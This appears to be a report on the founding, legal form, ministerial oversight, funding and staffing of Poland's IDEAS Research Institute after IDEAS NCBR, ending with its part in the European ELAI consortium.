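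## The new IDEAS Research Institute and its independence

### Setting up the institute

In October 2024, the government promised Piotr Sankowski an institute, but under Sejm's *Ustawa o instytutach badawczych* (2010), the act on state research institutes, a working group must first assess whether a new one is needed. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, the digital affairs ministry, appointed the group on 7 November and gave it two months to report, so the January opening the science minister had wanted was never realistic.

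The Council of Ministers created the IDEAS Research Institute on 25 February 2025 through the regulation *Rozporządzenie w sprawie utworzenia Instytutu Badawczego IDEAS* (Rada Ministrów, 2025). The institute became a legal person on 15 April, when it entered the court register, according to the deputy digital affairs minister's reply to parliament (Standerski, 2025). The regulation gave it 20 million złoty, basic equipment and free use of offices at 27 Królewska Street in Warsaw, the address of the digital affairs ministry.

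Two ministers supervise the IDEAS Research Institute. The digital affairs minister is responsible for civilian research, its practical use, international cooperation and services for public administration. The defence minister is responsible for research on military cybersecurity and national defence. Either minister can give the institute other tasks. The science minister, whose ministry had defended the choice of Grzegorz Borowik, has no supervisory role.

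At the launch, the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, promised "a home for Polish researchers" with competitive salaries, according to Polish Radio's *Poland launches new research institute to advance AI* (2025). The defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, talked about AI that would plan military operations and train soldiers. The planned research areas included machine vision, which is Tomasz Trzciński's field.

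The IT industry chamber had welcomed the promise of an institute in October, but it disliked the plan. In a letter of 10 February, PIIT (2025) pointed out that the government's 2020 AI policy had envisaged a "virtual" institute, a network of existing centres that would stay independent. It argued that a single institution could not cover such a broad remit effectively and would take leading scientists away from the universities. It wanted the central body to run a research network instead of starting its own projects. The regulation provides for stronger cooperation between research centres, but it created one institute with its own staff. The worry about universities was reasonable, but Sankowski and Trzciński have both kept their professorships, so the universities may mainly lose their scientists' time rather than the scientists.

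### Company and state research institute

The change of legal form brought the institute closer to ministers. The science minister had influenced the old company through its owner, NCBR, and its supervisory board, but the new institute has no owner or board between it and the government. The table compares the company in September 2024 with the institute.

| | IDEAS NCBR | IDEAS Research Institute |
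|---|---|---|
| Who picks the head | The supervisory board, whose members NCBR appointed | The government |
| Grounds for removal | None needed, unless the company's articles required them | At least two: a change in the institute's remit, or bankruptcy |
| Who sets the research programme | The management, under a plan that NCBR approved | The director, though ministers can add tasks |
| Who provides the money | NCBR, as capital, plus outside grants | The state, through grants and subsidies, plus outside grants and sales |
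| Who owns the results | The company | The institute, except for work that a ministry commissions |

The government announced Sankowski as head four months before the institute existed. Whatever formal procedure followed gave other candidates less of a chance than the competition he had lost. The scientists who protested in 2024 got the leader they wanted, but through a process that was no more open.

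Sankowski also has less control over his deputies than a company president might expect. Under the institute's statute, contained in Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Zarządzenie w sprawie nadania statutu Instytutowi Badawczemu IDEAS* (2025), each of the two supervising ministers appoints and dismisses one deputy director, sets that deputy's pay and decides whether the deputy may take outside work.

Polish company law lets shareholders dismiss a manager at any time, without giving a reason, unless the company's articles restrict this. In a state research institute, the supervising minister must dismiss the director if the institute goes bankrupt, and may do so if the government reorganises it by changing its subject or scope. Before such a reorganisation, a working group assesses the case within two months, and the director and the scientific council give their opinions. The supervising minister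 then consults the science minister and applies to the Council of Ministers, which issues a regulation. None of those consulted has a veto. A government that wanted a different director could use this route without accusing the current one of anything, but it would have to publish the new remit, and its motives would be easier to question than those of a board voting in secret.

The director makes all decisions not assigned to the scientific council. The council can adopt a new statute, subject to the ministers' approval, and must be consulted on the yearly financial plan, whereas the old company's council could only give opinions. Ten of the new council's 25 members represent the two ministers, ten come from the staff, and five come from science or business. The ministers' representatives therefore need at least three other members to join them to win a vote of the full council.

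The ministers can, however, influence the research without going through the council. They can add a task to the institute's yearly plan or assign one outside it, as long as the task falls within the scope of the statute. This is a weak limit, because the statute covers the natural sciences, engineering and the social sciences, with a particular emphasis on AI and other new technologies.

The new legal form does not guarantee funding. A state research institute has to cover its running costs from its income, and the state is not normally liable for its debts. But grants and subsidies count as income, which removes the accounting problem that made the old company's losses look so bad. The first 20 million złoty came with a grant agreement that set the institute's goals for 2025. The science ministry added a research subsidy of 1.39 million for that year, as announced in Ministerstwo Nauki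 i Szkolnictwa Wyższego's *o wysokości subwencji ze środków finansowych na utrzymanie i rozwój potencjału badawczego* (2025). The total is well below the 35 million that IDEAS NCBR spent in 2024, but the new institute had less than nine months of 2025 to spend it and had to build its staff from nothing.

The institute can sell its results, patents and licences. State bodies normally need permission to dispose of fixed assets worth more than 200,000 złoty, but the act exempts the commercialisation of research. The institute still needs the supervising minister's consent to set up a spin-out company. When a ministry commissions work, it owns the results and decides whether to release them, which could make it hard for researchers on defence projects to publish.

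Some of the arguments of 2024 could return under the new legal form. The act defines a state research institute as one whose research is aimed at practical use, so if the institute is criticised for a lack of applications, Sankowski cannot reply that it exists for basic research. But the new form addresses the science ministry's complaint that the company was hard to control, because a minister now approves the institute's accounts.

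### The ministries' answers to parliament

In June 2025, four members of parliament asked how the government would measure the institute's success and how the institute would hire people and handle conflicts of interest. Standerski replied on 16 July that the director ran the institute, made its decisions and represented it. The institute had plans for 2025 and 2026 but no multi-year strategy. The director was still working on how to raise money, including from Poland's National Science Centre and Horizon Europe, and the institute was still drafting its conflict-of-interest rules. Standerski pointed out that it had been operating for only eleven weeks.

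This was a fair excuse in July 2025, but the rules matter more here than at many institutes. ERC lists Sankowski as co-founder and chief scientific officer of MIM Solutions, a spin-off company, and Trzciński co-founded Tooploox. Their business experience is useful to an institute that has to find applications for its research, but it also means that the institute needs clear rules on contracts with companies linked to its managers, which is what the members of parliament had asked about. This does not imply that either man has done anything improper.

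Hiring of researchers was better regulated from the start. The statute requires a competition for every research post, with an advertisement, a committee that the director appoints but may not sit on, and an assessment method that makes candidates' results comparable. The director must publish the outcome on the institute's website. Applicants for research posts thus have a safeguard that Sankowski and Borowik lacked in 2024, when the supervisory board kept no record of its scores.

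The deputy defence minister, Bejda (2025), sent a similar reply and added that the institute was planning joint cybersecurity projects with the AI centre of Poland's cyber defence forces. Both ministries expected the scientific council to adopt rules on access to publicly funded results. The members of parliament had asked whether the rules would cover source code, training data and models, but neither ministry committed to this.

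In March 2026, the two ministers changed the make-up of the council. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Zarządzenie zmieniające zarządzenie w sprawie nadania statutu Instytutowi Badawczemu IDEAS* (2026) divides the ten staff seats between eight researchers and two research and technical employees. Six of the researchers must work full-time and hold a habilitation or the title of professor. The ministers made the change using their power to issue an institute's first statute. Almost a year after the institute opened, the council had therefore not yet replaced the ministers' rules with its own.

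### A bill on directors and subsidies

On 9 October 2025 the government sent parliament a bill, Rada Ministrów's *Projekt ustawy o zmianie ustawy o Narodowym Centrum Badań i Rozwoju* (2025), known as print 1807. It mainly concerned NCBR but would also amend the act on state research institutes. It would not change who appoints the institutes' directors, but it would require directors to hold at least a doctorate and bar people who had worked for the communist-era security services. Sitting directors who did not declare within 14 days that they met these requirements would automatically lose their posts. Sankowski has two doctorates and a habilitation, so he would meet the academic requirement.

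Two other changes would matter more to the institute. Sejm's *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o Narodowym Centrum Badań i Rozwoju* (2025), the version that the lower house passed on 21 November, would let a minister subsidise an institute's running costs for up to five years if the institute was no more than three years old. The director would have to submit a development plan and account for the money every year. The defence minister could also give an institute he supervises tasks outside its statute if national defence required them and the institute had qualified staff. The bill would therefore have offered Sankowski steadier funding but weakened one of the few limits on what a minister can ask of him.

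The Polish Senate proposed amendments on 10 December in *w sprawie ustawy o zmianie ustawy o Narodowym Centrum Badań i Rozwoju* (2025). The consolidated text of the NCBR act dated 15 June 2026 still has the old rules, so the changes had not taken effect by then.

### The end of IDEAS NCBR

IDEAS NCBR ceased to exist on 12 December 2025, when Akces NCBR took over all its assets, contracts and obligations. According to the merger notice IDEAS NCBR published in September, NCBR is the sole owner of Akces NCBR, so the assets stayed with the agency.

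The new institute is not the company's legal successor. On IDEAS NCBR's *About us* page, Akces NCBR denies any connection between the two. This is correct for contracts and property, but the institute has a similar name and the company's founding president. One of the company's former group leaders is the institute's director of research and development.

### Trzciński at the new institute

Trzciński probably left IDEAS NCBR between December 2024, when the company announced his ELLIS fellowship, and the end of February 2025, by which time all its research leaders had left. The announcement does not prove that he still worked there in December. He could not have joined the new institute's staff before it was created that spring.

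Trzciński is now the institute's director of research and development, a title also used in his Sektor 3.0 biography, *prof. dr hab. inż. Tomasz Trzciński*. The statute has no post with that name, so Sankowski probably created it under his own powers. If it is one of the two deputy directorships, a minister appointed him. The biography also says that he and his team won a best paper award in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

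He also still directs ELLIS Unit Warsaw, which is based at the institute. Warsaw University of Technology and the University of Warsaw have co-hosted the unit since December 2025, although Standerski had told parliament in July that the institute was not in formal talks with any university. Trzciński and Sankowski are professors at these universities. The arrangement partly provides the network that PIIT wanted, and it leaves the unit with two other hosts if a future government reorganises the institute.

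In November 2026 Trzciński commented on the institute's part in the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI), as reported in Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026). ELAI had won a European Commission competition to pilot a "virtual institute", in which researchers stay at their own institutions and work on shared problems. The University of Copenhagen leads the project, which has 33 partners and 21 supporting institutions in 17 countries. The partners include Oxford, Cambridge and EPFL, where Trzciński earned his doctorate. The IDEAS Research Institute is the only Polish partner.

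Trzciński said that taking part put the institute among Europe's leading AI research centres. He expected the institute and the ELLIS unit to gain access to shared European research funding, and their researchers to make contacts with the best scientists and centres in Europe and beyond. European money would make the institute less dependent on the two ministries for funding, though he did not discuss its independence from them.

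The sums are small, however. The Commission has set aside 17 million euros over five years. Split equally among the 33 partners, that would be about 103,000 euros each per year, enough for one or two researchers. The contacts are probably worth more to the institute than the money, especially if they help it win larger grants. The subject also suits Trzciński, because ELAI is meant to cover the efficiency of AI as well as its safety and security, and efficiency was the aim of his zero-waste programme. Work is due to start on 1 January 2027, once the partners have signed the grant agreement.
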